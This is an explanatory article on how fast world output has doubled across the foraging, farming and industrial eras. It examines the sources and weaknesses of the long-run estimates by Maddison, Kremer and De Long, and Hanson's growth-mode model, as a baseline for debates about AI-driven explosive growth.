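# How fast the world economy has doubled: farming, industry and the baseline for machine-driven growth

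## Doubling times and the three eras of world growth

World output, or gross world product, is the value of all the goods and services people produce in a year. For most of history it grew too slowly for anyone to notice in a lifetime. It probably took tens of thousands of years or more to double among foragers, something like a thousand years among farmers, and about twenty years in recent decades. *Modeling the Human Trajectory* (Roodman 2020) put world output at $1.6 billion in 10,000 BC and $73.6 trillion in 2019, both in 1990 dollars. That is about fifteen and a half doublings. Nearly nine of them took place over the almost twelve thousand years before 1820, and the rest in the two hundred years after.

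Artificial intelligence (AI) has made it a practical question whether the doubling time could fall again. If AI systems and robots did most of the work that people do, and factories could make them like any other equipment, an economy could build its own workforce. Nobody can test this in advance, so economists and forecasters have studied the long record to see how growth has changed before.

### Growth rates and doubling times

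Statisticians measure output as value added, so the flour in a loaf of bread counts only once. To compare years and countries, they must also adjust for inflation and differences in living costs. Our World in Data's *Global GDP over the long run* does this with "international dollars", a made-up currency in which one dollar buys the same quantity of goods in any country and any year.

The growth rate, g, is the percentage by which output rises in a year. After t years of growth at a constant rate, output is (1 + g)^t times what it was. Setting that equal to 2 and solving for t gives the doubling time:

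doubling time = ln 2 / ln(1 + g)

When the growth rate g is small, ln(1 + g) is almost the same as g, and ln 2 is about 0.693. So the doubling time is roughly 69.3 divided by the percentage rate, which most people round up to 70 because 70 is easier to divide. This "rule of 70" works well at ordinary growth rates but becomes less accurate at high ones.

| Growth per year | Doubling time, exact formula | Rule of 70 |
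|---|---|---|
| 0.1% | 693 years | 700 years |
| 3% | 23.4 years | 23.3 years |
| 10% | 7.3 years | 7 years |
| 30% | 2.6 years | 2.3 years |

World output has grown at around 3% a year in recent decades. A single country can grow at near 10% a year during an exceptional catch-up. Japan averaged 9.3% between 1950 and 1973, according to Angus Maddison, the economic historian whose estimates most of this field relies on (*The World Economy, 1–2001 AD*, 2003). No large economy has sustained 30%, the rate of world growth that writers on AI commonly take as the threshold of "explosive growth". Over ten years, an economy becomes a third larger at 3% growth and almost fourteen times as large at 30%.

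A doubling time describes the current speed of growth and is not a forecast. It is easier to understand than a percentage when growth is very slow, since hardly anyone has a feel for the difference between 0.0003% and 0.003% a year.

### Exponential and hyperbolic growth

Much of the argument over the historical record depends on the difference between exponential and hyperbolic growth. Growth is exponential when the percentage rate stays the same, as with savings at a fixed rate of interest, so the doubling time never changes. People often use the word more loosely for any growth that speeds up. Growth is hyperbolic when the percentage rate rises as the economy gets larger. In the strict form, the rate is proportional to size, so an economy that is twice as big grows at twice the percentage rate and its next doubling takes half as long.

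Two imaginary economies start at size 1 and each take 1,000 years to double for the first time. One grows exponentially, at a constant 0.07% a year.

| Size | Exponential: year reached | Hyperbolic: year reached | Hyperbolic: yearly growth rate at that size |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 | 0 | 0.05% |
| 2 | 1,000 | 1,000 | 0.1% |
| 4 | 2,000 | 1,500 | 0.2% |
| 8 | 3,000 | 1,750 | 0.4% |
| 16 | 4,000 | 1,875 | 0.8% |
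| 32 | 5,000 | 1,938 | 1.6% |
| 64 | 6,000 | 1,969 | 3.2% |

The hyperbolic economy's first doubling takes 1,000 years, the next 500, the next 250, and so on, so the total never passes 2,000 years. The curve therefore fits infinitely many doublings into the time before year 2000 and reaches infinity on that date. If the growth rate rises less than proportionally with size, the doublings shorten more gradually, but the curve still reaches infinity at a finite date. No real economy can grow to infinite size. Roodman takes such infinities as a sign that a model has left the range of conditions in which it is accurate, which leaves open how large the economy could get before that happens.

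Exponential and hyperbolic growth both look like a hockey stick on an ordinary graph, with a long flat stretch and then a sudden rise, so they are hard to tell apart by eye. They are easier to distinguish on a logarithmic scale, which spaces 1, 10, 100 and 1,000 equally up the axis. Exponential growth then appears as a straight line whose steepness shows the growth rate, while hyperbolic growth still curves upward until it is vertical. When Roodman plotted world output since 10,000 BC this way, the points curved well away from the best-fitting straight line.

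They lined up only after he also stretched the time axis, so that 1,000, 100 and 10 years before a chosen explosion date were evenly spaced. The imaginary economy shows why this works. Its size always equals 2,000 divided by the number of years left, so it grows tenfold each time the years left fall to a tenth.

Data for most of history are sparse and imprecise, so even on a log scale, a few straight segments, each steeper than the one before, look a lot like a smooth upward curve.

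### The Malthusian economy

Nobody recorded world output in the Middle Ages or the Stone Age, so researchers mostly infer it from population estimates. This is reasonable only if population and output moved together. The reason to think they did comes from Thomas Malthus, the English clergyman who published his essay on population in 1798.

Malthus's argument depends on two assumptions. The first is that land is limited, so the average harvest per farmer falls as more people farm it. The second is that when people are better off, more of their children survive and the population grows. CORE Econ's textbook chapter *Explaining the flat part of the hockey stick* gives an example in which 1,500 farmers each produce 500 kg of grain, just enough to keep the population steady. A better plough raises the harvest to 600 kg each. Families are now above subsistence, so the population grows and each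 farmer has less land. Growth stops when there are 2,100 farmers producing 500 kg each. Total output and population have both risen by 40%, but the average farmer is as poor as before.

In such an economy, better technology increases the population but not income per person, so population and output grow at the same rate and have the same doubling time.

England has unusually good medieval records, and they fit this pattern fairly well. The plague arrived in 1348 and within three years had cut the population from 4.8 million to 2.6 million, according to Our World in Data's *Breaking out of the Malthusian trap* (2020). The survivors abandoned the poorest land, and by the end of the century average income was almost 50% higher. Between 1450 and 1650, English output more than doubled, but income per person did not rise, because the population grew just as fast.

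Malthus's theory fits English wages better than it fits income per person. On an index where 1860 is 100, CORE Econ puts wages at 61 in the 1280s, 96 in the 1490s, when England had only 2.3 million people, and 57 in the 1610s, after the population had recovered to 4.7 million. Income per person, however, stayed near its higher, post-plague level. Part of the gap may come from what wage series leave out, such as profits, rents and the number of days people worked, and Maddison objected to using wages as a measure of income on these grounds. Either way, "subsistence" seems to have been a looser constraint than the grain example suggests.

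Ashraf and Galor (2011), in *Dynamics and Stagnation in the Malthusian Epoch*, tested the theory across countries for the years 1, 1000 and 1500. To get a measure of technology that did not itself depend on population, they used how early each region took up farming, which they traced to its native wild plants and animals. Regions with better technology or better land had markedly denser populations. The effect on income per person was about a tenth as large and statistically indistinguishable from zero. The density result is more convincing than the income result, because the income data come from Maddison, whose early figures are largely conjecture. He gives China and Western Europe the same 450 dollars a head in AD 1, for example, and a modest effect might not show up in figures that vary so little.

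Population is a decent stand-in for output over millennia but a risky one over a century or two. On Maddison's estimates, income per person rose by about half between 1000 and 1820, which adds only 0.05 percentage points a year to the growth of output. That is small compared with the growth in output over several thousand years, when it multiplied some hundreds of times. But a 50% change in income within a single century changes annual growth by 0.4 percentage points, more than the whole growth rate of world output at the time. Many of the early output figures are also just population estimates multiplied by an assumed income, so their close match with population is no evidence for the theory.

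After about 1800, population growth is no longer a good substitute for output growth. Between 1500 and 1820, in Maddison's figures, world output grew by 0.32% a year and population by 0.27%, so population accounted for most of the growth. Between 1820 and 1870 the rates were 0.93% and 0.40%, and between 1950 and 1973 they were 4.90% and 1.93%. The change began earlier in England, where both population and income per person rose from around 1685. Later, as countries grew rich, families became smaller, the opposite of what Malthus assumed. World population growth peaked at 2.1% a year in 1968 and had fallen by half by the time Roodman wrote, yet world output still doubled between 2000 and 2019.

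### Foraging, farming and industry

Most accounts divide the history of world growth into three eras. The dates below are roughly those in *A note on historical economic growth*, from the blog Cold Takes. The doubling times for foraging and farming follow from the world population table in Kremer's *Population Growth and Technological Change* (1993), and those for industry follow from the output estimates of Maddison and Roodman. All these figures are estimates, and researchers heavily dispute the early ones.

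| Era | Rough dates | Rough doubling time |
|---|---|---|
| Foraging | until about 10,000 years ago | 20,000 to 230,000 years |
| Farming | from about 10,000 years ago to about 1800 | 900 to 1,500 years on average |
| Industry | since about 1800 | about 75 years at first, 15 to 25 years since 1950 |

The average doubling time for the farming era depends on the start date. Kremer's table puts world population at 4 million in 10,000 BC, 5 million in 5000 BC and 900 million in 1800, which gives a doubling time of about 1,500 years from 10,000 BC or about 900 from 5000 BC. Growth also varied widely within the era. World output doubled about every 215 years between 1500 and 1820, before most of the world had any industry.

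Estimates of growth over shorter periods can differ widely. Kremer and Maddison both put world population at about 265 million in the year 1000, but for AD 1 Kremer has 170 million and Maddison 231 million. The doubling time over that millennium is therefore 1,600 years using Kremer's estimates and 4,700 using Maddison's, a threefold difference that comes from the uncertain population in AD 1.

No plausible correction of this kind would close the gap in growth rates between the farming era and the present. It is less certain whether farmers' economies grew faster than foragers', and how growth rates changed between the farming era and today.

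### Why the record matters for AI

The long historical record is the only evidence of the whole economy changing speed. Growth in the leading economies has been fairly steady over the past century, so a forecaster who looks only at that period will naturally expect more of the same. Over the longer record, AI Impacts' *Historical economic growth trends* finds growth rates that range over five orders of magnitude.

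Cold Takes makes limited use of this history, to answer the objection that a growth explosion would break a pattern of constant growth and so needs extraordinary proof. If growth has sped up enormously before, there was no such pattern to break. That seems right, but it only reduces the proof needed. It does not show that another speed-up is coming or that AI would cause one.

AI might speed up growth by restoring a feedback loop from the Malthusian economy, in which extra output fed extra people, who worked and produced more output. Smaller families ended that loop, but an economy with a machine workforce could use its extra output to build extra workers. Coefficient Giving's *Could Advanced AI Drive Explosive Economic Growth?* reports that standard growth models typically predict explosive growth once capital can substitute very well for labour. However, AI Impacts acknowledges that growth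 over the last half-century has fallen far behind the long-run trend of acceleration.

The implications of past growth also depend on its pattern, for which there are three main accounts. Hanson (1998), in *Long-Term Growth As A Sequence of Exponential Modes*, describes a few long periods of steady exponential growth, or "growth modes", each much faster than the one before. Kremer describes one continuous acceleration, in which a larger population produced more new ideas and those ideas allowed the population to grow faster still. Garfinkel (2020), in *Does Economic History Point Toward a Singularity?*, finds a single break around the Industrial Revolution to be at least as consistent with the evidence, and considers most of the earlier data too unreliable to reveal a pattern.

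## How output was estimated for times without statistics

Hanson, Kremer and Garfinkel disagree about the shape of past growth, but they are arguing over much the same numbers. Hanson relied mainly on output figures that the economist Brad De Long drew up in 1998, according to Roodman's essay for the grantmaker Open Philanthropy. De Long took his population figures from Kremer, whose sources Garfinkel investigated.

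Any estimate of world output before about 1820 is the product of two uncertain numbers, the world's population and the average output per person. There is some direct evidence for population, such as the censuses of ancient China and Rome, but very little for income before the late Middle Ages. Researchers have therefore had to assume a figure for income or infer one from other evidence.

### Where the population figures come from

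Kremer's table starts with 125,000 people in 1 million BC and combines several sources. For the foraging era he used a 1960 article by the ecologist Edward Deevey. From 10,000 BC to 1900 he used the *Atlas of World Population History* (1978) by Colin McEvedy and Richard Jones, and after that mostly United Nations yearbooks.

Combining population estimates from different sources can change the calculated growth rate. Kremer lists 3.34 million people in 25,000 BC and 4 million in 10,000 BC, which implies one doubling in 58,000 years. But the first figure comes from Deevey and the second from the atlas, and Deevey's figure for 10,000 BC was higher. To avoid mixing the two sources, Kremer calculated growth over those 15,000 years from Deevey alone, which gives a doubling time of about 22,000 years. The low end of the usual range for foragers depends on which calculation is used.

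The atlas consists mostly of regional estimates that begin in 400 BC, and it has much less information on earlier dates. As far as Garfinkel could tell in *Does Economic History Point Toward a Singularity?*, Kremer's figures for 10,000 BC to 400 BC all go back to a single speculative paragraph in a decades-old book. That period accounts for seven rows of Kremer's table and four-fifths of the time since 10,000 BC.

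Newberry, in *How have global population and GDP per capita changed over human history?*, a background report for the book *What We Owe the Future*, compared six population datasets and concluded that all six rest on educated guesswork. Newberry thought genetic and archaeological evidence was still too patchy to yield world totals. Good guesswork adds up many regional estimates and adjusts them for stated reasons. McEvedy and Jones used a much weaker method for the time before 10,000 BC, reasoning partly from the density of present-day gorillas. They joked that on rare occasions they had "pulled figures out of the sky".

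Most compilers start from an earlier compiler's figures and change a few. McEvedy and Jones relied heavily on older work, especially a 1948 study of medieval Britain. Maddison used their atlas to fill gaps and drew on it for all his estimates before 1500. The History Database of the Global Environment (HYDE), a Dutch database of past population and land use, is nearly identical to the atlas until the mid-twentieth century, apart from some regional additions that Newberry could not identify.

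The datasets with other origins are no better. The French demographer Jean-Noël Biraben wrote in 1980 that he had lacked the means and the time to go through the documents, so he drew a curve through published figures and extended it into the past. The demographer John Durand graded the economist Colin Clark's 1967 estimates from A to D. He gave most of them a D, which meant that Clark had assumed a growth rate without data for that time or place. Newberry could not find the source of the United Nations' figures for the years before 1950.

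Agreement between the datasets is therefore weak evidence that they are right. De Long noted in 1998 that nearly all the long-run estimates were close together, but that this did not make them correct. The one exception he knew of had about eight times as many people as the others around 5000 BC. In *Was an Industrial Revolution Inevitable?*, Jones (1999) also copied Kremer's column, almost unchanged, as the data for a theoretical model of very long-run growth.

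Utrecht University's newest published version of HYDE appears to be 3.5. *HYDE data for the Global Carbon Budget (2025)* (Klein Goldewijk, 2025) describes it as covering 10,000 BC to 2024. It has better dates for the start of farming, based on radiocarbon evidence and a survey of archaeologists, and much new satellite data on land use. The paper's list of major updates includes no new source for early population totals.

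### Maddison's subsistence income

To estimate income per person, Maddison assumed that people in the poorest societies produced about $400 each a year in 1990 international dollars, roughly the least a population could live on. He worked backwards from later data towards that figure, using clues such as the share of people living in towns, and often used $400 itself where he had no later data.

Maddison openly stated his assumptions, several of which Brezis (2001) quoted in a review of *The World Economy: A Millennial Perspective*. Maddison assumed $400 a head for the Americas and the lands of the later Soviet Union throughout the first millennium. For Austria, Denmark, Finland and Sweden, he assumed that income grew by 0.17% a year between 1500 and 1820, a total rise of 72%.

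Brezis wondered whether anyone should publish such guesses. She thought growth theorists, who wanted data to test their models, took less care over its quality than historians did. She also worried that a first guess might bias every later estimate towards it. She proposed that groups of specialists agree on common estimates, although that would not help much if they all started from Maddison's figures.

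The economic historian Gregory Clark was far harsher, calling the numbers for the years before 1820 "fictions" in a 2009 review of Maddison's *Contours of the World Economy*. Of 27 incomes that Maddison listed for the year 1000, 26 lay between $400 and $450. Most societies had incomes well above that by 1820, when better data begin, so these low figures guaranteed that his estimates would show growth in between. Clark pointed out that if Maddison had chosen $700 instead, the estimates would have shown no growth from AD 1 to 1820.

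Clark argued that Maddison's figure of $400 is too low, starting with food. At 1990 American prices, $400 would buy about three-quarters of a kilogram of bread a day, which Clark reckoned at 1,500 kilocalories, and leave nothing for clothes, fuel or shelter. Anthropologists who recorded what present-day foragers and shifting cultivators eat found a median of 2,340 kilocalories a day, much of it from meat, which costs more than bread. Clark estimated that the foragers' food alone was worth at least twice Maddison's figure.

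He then turned to wages. If 40% of people work 300 days a year and wages make up 70% of all income, a society living on $400 a head would pay a labourer the equivalent of about 1.5 kg of bread a day. English farm labourers earned the equivalent of 7 kg a day in 1209 and 9 kg in the 1440s. They may not have found 300 days of work a year, but a gap this wide is hard to explain by that alone.

Later estimates of European income have moved closer to Clark's. Khan (2010), in *Was the medieval European peasant wealthier than an African?*, reported on research led from the University of Warwick that put English income at about $1,000 in the late Middle Ages and above $800 just before the Black Death. In a 2014 article excerpted by Equitable Growth, the economic historian Emanuele Felice summarised revisions by Jutta Bolt and Jan Luiten van Zanden, who put European income in 1500 above $1,000, compared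 with Maddison's $771, and reported estimates of about $700 for the Roman Empire and $600 for ancient Mesopotamia.

Raising all income estimates before 1500 by the same proportion does not change the doubling times for that period. If everyone before 1500 was twice as rich as Maddison thought, the output estimates for AD 1 and 1500 both double, so growth between them stays the same and only the later rise to modern incomes gets smaller. Errors that vary over time distort the doubling times more. If European income was already above $1,000 in 1500, more of Europe's growth took place in the late Middle Ages and less in the three centuries before industry.

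### De Long's method

In *Estimates of World GDP, One Million B.C.* (1998), De Long inferred income from how fast the population was growing. He wanted a series that went back a million years, without assuming that income was constant until 1500.

1. He took world population from Kremer, and income per person since 1820 from Maddison.
2. He plotted income against population growth. Until about the Second World War, the two rose together. Each extra percentage point of yearly population growth went with $1,165 more income per person, and a straight line accounted for some 84% of the variation.
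3. He gave this a Malthusian explanation, in which slow population growth is a sign that incomes were barely above subsistence.
4. He used the fitted line to turn population growth before 1820 into income per person.
5. He multiplied income by population to get world output.

De Long's earliest rows, where the population hardly grows, have an income of about $340. His method is therefore roughly

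income per person = $340 + $1,165 × population growth in % a year

In Kremer's estimates, population grows by 0.066% a year after 3000 BC. At that rate, the formula gives output per person of $340 + $77 = $417, close to the $420 in De Long's table. Multiplying $420 by the 14 million people then alive gives total output of $5.9 billion. This simplified formula fits some other rows of the table less closely.

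When De Long reprinted the paper in 2014 on the website of Equitable Growth, a Washington research centre, he added an argument for the Malthusian step, which he joked lets economists "make data up out of thin air". European settlers in the Americas, who had plenty of land, grew in number by roughly 2.5% a year, doubling about every generation. World population grew by only 0.07% a year between 5000 BC and 1345. De Long concluded that a shortage of resources must have held it back.

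That argument gives good reason to think most people were poor, but much weaker reason to infer changes in income from changes in population growth. De Long fitted his line to a period when world population grew by about 0.4% to 1.1% a year, then applied it to millennia when growth was mostly below 0.2%. Income and population growth were both rising over the period he fitted, so they would have correlated even if neither had caused the other. When population growth is as low as it was in those millennia, most of each income estimate is just the $340 that the line gives for zero growth.

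The method produces some odd results. In De Long's table, the average person is slightly richer in 800 BC ($530) than in AD 1600 ($524). War and disease can slow population growth without making the survivors poorer, as the Black Death did in England, but the formula would still give a lower income.

Foragers are an even harder case. The table gives them some of its lowest incomes, about $340, because their population hardly grew. Yet De Long wrote in 2014 that men averaged 69 inches (175 cm) before farming, as tall as men today, and 63 inches (160 cm) in later preindustrial societies. He took short stature as a sign of poverty, so by his own test the foragers should have been better off than the farmers. Clark's figures show a smaller gap, with a median of 166 cm for societies in AD 1000 or earlier and 169 cm for Europeans of the Middle and New Stone Ages, against 168 cm for Englishmen around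 1820. Height also depends on disease and the kind of food people eat, but neither set of figures supports a steady rise in living standards from foraging to farming.

### The three series and the adjustment for new goods

De Long published three versions of his output figures. The "ex-Nordhaus" series uses only the method above. The "preferred" series adds an adjustment for new kinds of goods. The "constant pre-1500" series includes the same adjustment but does not infer income from population growth. It holds income fixed until 1500 and then uses Maddison's preferred growth rates.

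The adjustment is named after the economist William Nordhaus, who argued that ordinary statistics greatly understate growth because they miss the value of new products. Maddison's method values past output at recent prices and does not count the benefit of the wider choice people now have. De Long wrote that he would be "extremely unhappy" to keep his income but lose the right to buy anything invented since 1800.

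De Long estimated that three-quarters of world spending goes on kinds of goods that did not exist in 1800. In some growth models, real output is proportional to purchasing power multiplied by the number of goods available. If only a quarter of today's spending is on old kinds of goods, that suggests the new kinds have raised real output fourfold. He admitted that the choice was somewhat arbitrary.

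De Long spread the gain over the two centuries after 1800. Because he kept 1990 as the base year, the adjustment lowers his estimates of earlier incomes, reducing the 1800 figure from $722 to $195. It adds about 0.7 percentage points a year to growth between 1800 and 2000 and has almost no effect on growth before then. The break around the Industrial Revolution therefore looks sharper in his "preferred" series because of an assumption he made for other reasons.

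Newberry preferred the ex-Nordhaus series. He objected that the factor of four was arbitrary, and that a person who grew up around 1800 would not miss modern goods the way De Long would. The second objection is about happiness more than output, and a new medicine benefits even a patient who never knew to want it. But the ex-Nordhaus figures are safer to compare with today's growth of about 3% a year, because official statistics include no comparable adjustment.

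### Doubling times from De Long's figures

The table below gives De Long's figures for output, in billions of 1990 dollars, and population, in millions. Each doubling time is in years, covers the period since the row above, and is rounded to two significant figures. The entries for 2000 were projections when he wrote.

| Year | Output, preferred | Doubling time | Output, ex-Nordhaus | Doubling time | Population | Doubling time |
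|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10,000 BC | 0.37 | | 1.38 | | 4 | |
| 5000 BC | 0.51 | 11,000 | 1.91 | 11,000 | 5 | 16,000 |
| 1000 BC | 6.35 | 1,100 | 23.55 | 1,100 | 50 | 1,200 |
| AD 1 | 18.50 | 650 | 68.65 | 650 | 170 | 570 |
| 1000 | 35.31 | 1,100 | 131.00 | 1,100 | 265 | 1,600 |
| 1500 | 58.67 | 680 | 217.64 | 680 | 425 | 730 |
| 1700 | 99.80 | 260 | 370.26 | 260 | 610 | 380 |
| 1800 | 175.24 | 120 | 650.11 | 120 | 900 | 180 |
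| 1900 | 1,102.96 | 38 | 2,052.38 | 60 | 1,625 | 120 |
| 1950 | 4,081.81 | 26 | 5,379.21 | 36 | 2,516 | 79 |
| 2000 | 41,016.69 | 15 | 38,281.97 | 18 | 6,272 | 38 |

Output and population doubled at similar rates until 1500, as expected, since De Long calculated output from population. From 10,000 BC to AD 1, population doubled on average about every 1,850 years and output about every 1,770.

Between 5000 BC and 1500, the doubling times of population and output differ most in the first millennium AD, at 1,600 years for population and 1,100 for output. This difference comes mostly from the choice of end date. Kremer's population estimates grow unusually fast around the year 1000, so De Long's method gives that year a high income. Over the period from AD 1 to 1200, the doubling times are 1,100 years for population and 1,200 for output. The method also implies that world output fell by 9% between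 1000 and 1300, while population rose by more than a third.

Doubling times do not shorten steadily, either. On both measures, growth was slower in the first millennium AD than in the thousand years before it. That slowdown could be real or could come from a wrong population figure for AD 1, and the competing interpretations of the record depend partly on which explanation is correct.

HYDE's compilers have published rough error ranges, quoted by Newberry, of 5% either way in 1900, 10% in 1800, 25% in 1700, 75% in AD 1 and 95% in 10,000 BC. They based these partly on their own judgement and asked readers to treat them with care. Applied to Kremer's 170 million for AD 1, a 75% error gives a range of about 43 million to 298 million. If the figure for the year 1000 is right, population over that millennium could have done anything from doubling every 380 years to shrinking.

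Averages over very long periods are much more reliable. The 95% range for the population in 10,000 BC is 0.2 million to 7.8 million, a 39-fold spread. But with 170 million people in AD 1, the average doubling time over the ten thousand years in between ranges only from about 1,000 to 2,200 years. The record is therefore good enough to estimate a rough average for the farming era, but it is little help in judging whether growth was faster in one early millennium than in the next.

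The evidence that doubling times shortened after 1500 is stronger, but the details are still uncertain. Garfinkel describes population estimates for most of the world between 1500 and 1800 as guesses too. He recalls that as late as the 1970s, estimates of China's population at the time differed by up to 15%.

### How newer datasets join the pieces

Researchers at the University of Groningen have continued Maddison's work as the Maddison Project. Their latest release appears to be the *Maddison Project Database 2023* (Bolt and van Zanden, 2024), which covers 169 countries up to 2022. The Groningen Growth and Development Centre had announced no newer version on its news page by August 2026.

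Our World in Data's long-run output chart covers AD 1 to 2025 and joins three datasets. From 1990 onward, it uses World Bank figures in 2021 international dollars. For 1820 to 1990, its compilers work backward from the World Bank's 1990 figure using growth rates from the Maddison Project's 2023 data. For earlier years, they use growth rates from the last database Maddison himself released, in 2010.

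Joining the datasets by growth rates avoids a jump where they meet, since each uses different prices. It also means an update to the chart can leave the growth rates for the early centuries unchanged. The compilers last updated the chart in July 2026, but its growth rates before 1820 are still Maddison's, which rely on the $400 assumption.

The site's population series also combines several sources. An older description from Our World in Data gives HYDE as the source up to 1799, the Swedish foundation Gapminder from 1800 to 1949, and the United Nations from 1950. A later page from Our World in Data (2025) cites HYDE 3.3, two versions behind the newest. For most of the past, this series and Kremer's are not independent, because both derive from the same atlas.

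### Comparing incomes across millennia

Even with perfect records of past output, comparing countries would require adjusting for differences in prices. Maddison used 1990 price levels to convert each country's income into international dollars, then projected that income backwards using the country's own growth rates. This assumes that differences in the cost of living between countries stayed the same for centuries, and it is hard to see why the differences of 1990 should have held in the Roman Empire. In the passage that Equitable Growth quoted, Felice complained that Maddison and his successors largely ignored this problem.

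Maddison projected relative incomes into the past using a single modern set of prices, and independent estimates often differed markedly from his projections. In *Rebasing 'Maddison'* (2018), Bolt, Inklaar and colleagues acknowledged these differences and built a new measure for the Maddison Project that used income comparisons from many different years, including historical ones.

The project has since partly returned to Maddison's approach. In work for the OECD, Bolt and van Zanden tested several methods against independent estimates of relative income from before 1940. Switching from 1990 prices to 2011 prices did not improve the match, probably because 2011 is even further from that period. A method that used all the price comparisons since 1950 avoided that bias, but it gave many countries incomes too low to live on in earlier years. Bolt and van Zanden judged Maddison's 1990 prices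 "probably the best compromise solution" for historical work. *Maddison-style estimates of the evolution of the world economy* (Bolt and van Zanden, 2025), the paper behind the 2023 release, compares the biases of the 1990, 2011 and multiple-year approaches.

This is a modest defence. Its test covers only periods with independent estimates to check against, so it offers little evidence about Rome or Mesopotamia. However, the objection matters less for doubling times than for comparisons of living standards. Wrong relative prices give some countries too much weight in the world total, but this barely affects the world growth rate if all regions grow at about the same rate. The error is larger when some regions grow faster than others, as Western Europe and North America did in the nineteenth century.

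## The view that history is a sequence of steady growth rates

Hanson, an economist at George Mason University, assumed that foraging, farming and industry each had a steady growth rate. He tested how well a formula combining a few such rates, one taking over from another, could reproduce De Long's figures for world output. As far as he knew, nobody had tried this before, although several writers had drawn similar curves on graphs of population.

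Hanson finished the first version of the paper in September 1998 and revised it in May and October 2000. The numbers below come from the May 2000 version unless noted otherwise. In that version's abstract, he wrote that the next growth mode might have a doubling time "measured in weeks, not years". In a later abstract, he changed weeks to days but added that the evidence only "weakly suggests" this.

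### The data

Hanson used 54 estimates of world output between 2 million BC and AD 2000. Most come from De Long's "preferred" series, which includes a fourfold gain for new kinds of goods after 1800. Hanson measured output by the number of people it could support at a subsistence income, so his pre-industrial figures are close to the world's population.

He did not trust Deevey's figures for three dates before 10,000 BC and replaced them with two newer estimates. Genetic evidence suggested a population of about 10,000 in 2 million BC. Another study gave about half a million people between 1 million and 500,000 BC, and he used 750,000 BC as the date.

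The model is fitted to only three numbers for nearly all of the foraging era: these two and the 4 million people in 10,000 BC. They imply that population doubled about every 220,000 years before 750,000 BC and about every 250,000 years after. Those rates are close, but two intervals are hardly enough to show that growth was steady for two million years. The geneticists wrote only that they could not reject exponential growth.

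### Adding exponentials together

The simplest way to combine growth modes is to treat world output as their sum, with each mode growing at a constant rate. A new mode starts out tiny but eventually overtakes the old one because it doubles more often. The growth rate of total output is the average of the modes' growth rates, weighted by their shares of output, so it rises as the faster mode's share increases.

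Hanson needed four such terms to get a good fit. The table shows them next to the results of his other model, which has three.

| Mode | Sum: doubling time | Sum: largest term from | CES: doubling time | CES: dominant from |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Foraging ("hunting") | 230,000 years | 2 million BC | 224,000 years | 2 million BC |
| Farming | 860 years | 4700 BC | 909 years | 4856 BC |
| Unnamed | 58 years | 1730 | none | none |
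| Industry | 15 years | 1903 | 6.3 years | 2020 |

The term with a 58-year doubling time does not match any familiar era. Hanson found it hard to interpret and thought it served only to slow the transition from farming to industry. Adding the farming and industry terms alone makes that transition too fast. If a mode that doubles every 15 years is added to one that doubles every 860, the faster mode's share of the total rises from 10% to 90% in less than a century. In De Long's figures, growth was already speeding up between 1500 and 1700 and continued to do so until the late twentieth century. When Hanson tried only three terms, the fit was visibly much worse.

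### A formula for sharp and gradual transitions

To let each transition be as fast or as slow as the data required, Hanson replaced addition with a formula that economists use to combine inputs such as capital and labour. It is called a constant elasticity of substitution, or CES, function:

C = (x^a + y^a)^(1/a)

Here x is the output of the old mode, y is the output of the new one, and the power a controls how they combine.

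- When a is 1, the formula is ordinary addition.
- When a is very large, C is almost equal to the larger of x and y, so the economy switches abruptly to the faster mode.
- As a falls towards 0, the transition becomes slower and slower.
- When a is a large negative number, C is almost equal to the smaller of x and y, so the slower mode holds the economy back.

To combine three modes, Hanson first combined foraging with farming, then combined the result with industry, using a different power each time.

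The growth rate of C is again a weighted average of the two modes' growth rates. The weight on the new mode is

w = y^a / (x^a + y^a)

For w to rise from 10% to 90%, (y/x)^a has to increase 81-fold. How long that takes depends heavily on a. Hanson's best fit gave a = 2.4 for the transition to farming, so farming had to grow only about sixfold relative to foraging. At a doubling time of 909 years, that takes about 2,400 years, far less than the 224,000 years that foragers took to double.

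For the transition to industry, the best fit was 0.094. At that value, industry has to grow by a factor of about 2 × 10^20 relative to farming before its weight reaches 90%. Even with a doubling every 6.3 years, this takes around 430 years, from about 1800 to the 2230s. The world is therefore still in the middle of the transition, which is how Hanson reconciled an industrial doubling time of 6.3 years with an economy that was doubling about every 15 years when he wrote.

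He attributed the difference to how the old and new ways of life affected each other. A power above 1 means two modes are substitutes. Foragers and farmers competed for the same land and labour, so farming largely displaced foraging. A power below 1 means the modes are complements, each making the other more productive. Better farming freed workers for industry, and industry supplied farmers with better technology.

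This is a reasonable story, but the fitted powers are weak evidence for it. They measure how abruptly the growth rate changed, and many things could have made the industrial transition slow. The estimate for farming also depends on very sparse data, since Kremer's table has no population figure between 10,000 BC and 5000 BC.

### How well the models fit

Hanson reported an average error of 1.8% for the sum and 1.7% for the CES model. The best-fitting hyperbola had an average error of 10% and reached infinity in 2004. Most of the error in his own models came from swings lasting roughly 500 to 1,500 years, which he did not try to explain.

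These percentages seem to refer to the logarithm of output. In De Long's preferred series, output almost tripled in the thousand years before AD 1 and less than doubled in the thousand years after, so no steady growth rate could match output itself to within 2%. When output is enough to support 170 million people, an error of 1.8% in its logarithm is an error of about 40% in output, which is still a good fit for data of this kind. But the comparison with the hyperbola is less fair than it looks, because each of Hanson's models has eight adjustable numbers and a simple hyperbola has two or three.

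As a better test, Hanson refitted both models to only the figures up to 1900 and compared their forecasts with the growth that followed. In the data, output rose 37-fold between 1900 and 2000. The sum of exponentials predicted a 35-fold rise. The CES model predicted only a 22-fold rise, mainly because it now dated industry's dominance to about 2060 instead of 2020. But its estimate of the industrial doubling time barely changed, from 6.3 years to 6.4. Hanson concluded that his estimates of growth rates were more reliable than his estimates of dates.

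The success of the sum is impressive, but Hanson had already seen the twentieth-century data when he decided to use four terms. De Long's allowance for new goods also doubles the measured growth of that century. Without it, output rose only 19-fold. The allowance raises growth before 1900 too, so part of what the model "predicted" was an assumption already built into the earlier data.

The years since 2000 provide another test. With Hanson's published numbers, the CES model implies that world output should have grown about 2.7-fold between 2000 and 2019, and the sum implies about 2.4-fold. Output actually doubled, or grew about 2.3-fold if De Long's allowance for new goods continued at the same rate. The sum was therefore closer in both tests, but Hanson preferred the CES model, which produces his most dramatic forecasts.

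### Why a new mode would appear

On this view, only a handful of the thousands of big changes in economic history altered the long-run growth rate. The rest, including inventions as important as writing, either made little lasting difference to growth or were part of the steady growth of their era. In IEEE Spectrum's *Economics Of The Singularity* (2008), Hanson argued that this is to be expected, because a great improvement in one part of a large system usually makes only a small difference to the whole, and the world economy has more parts than anything else people have made.

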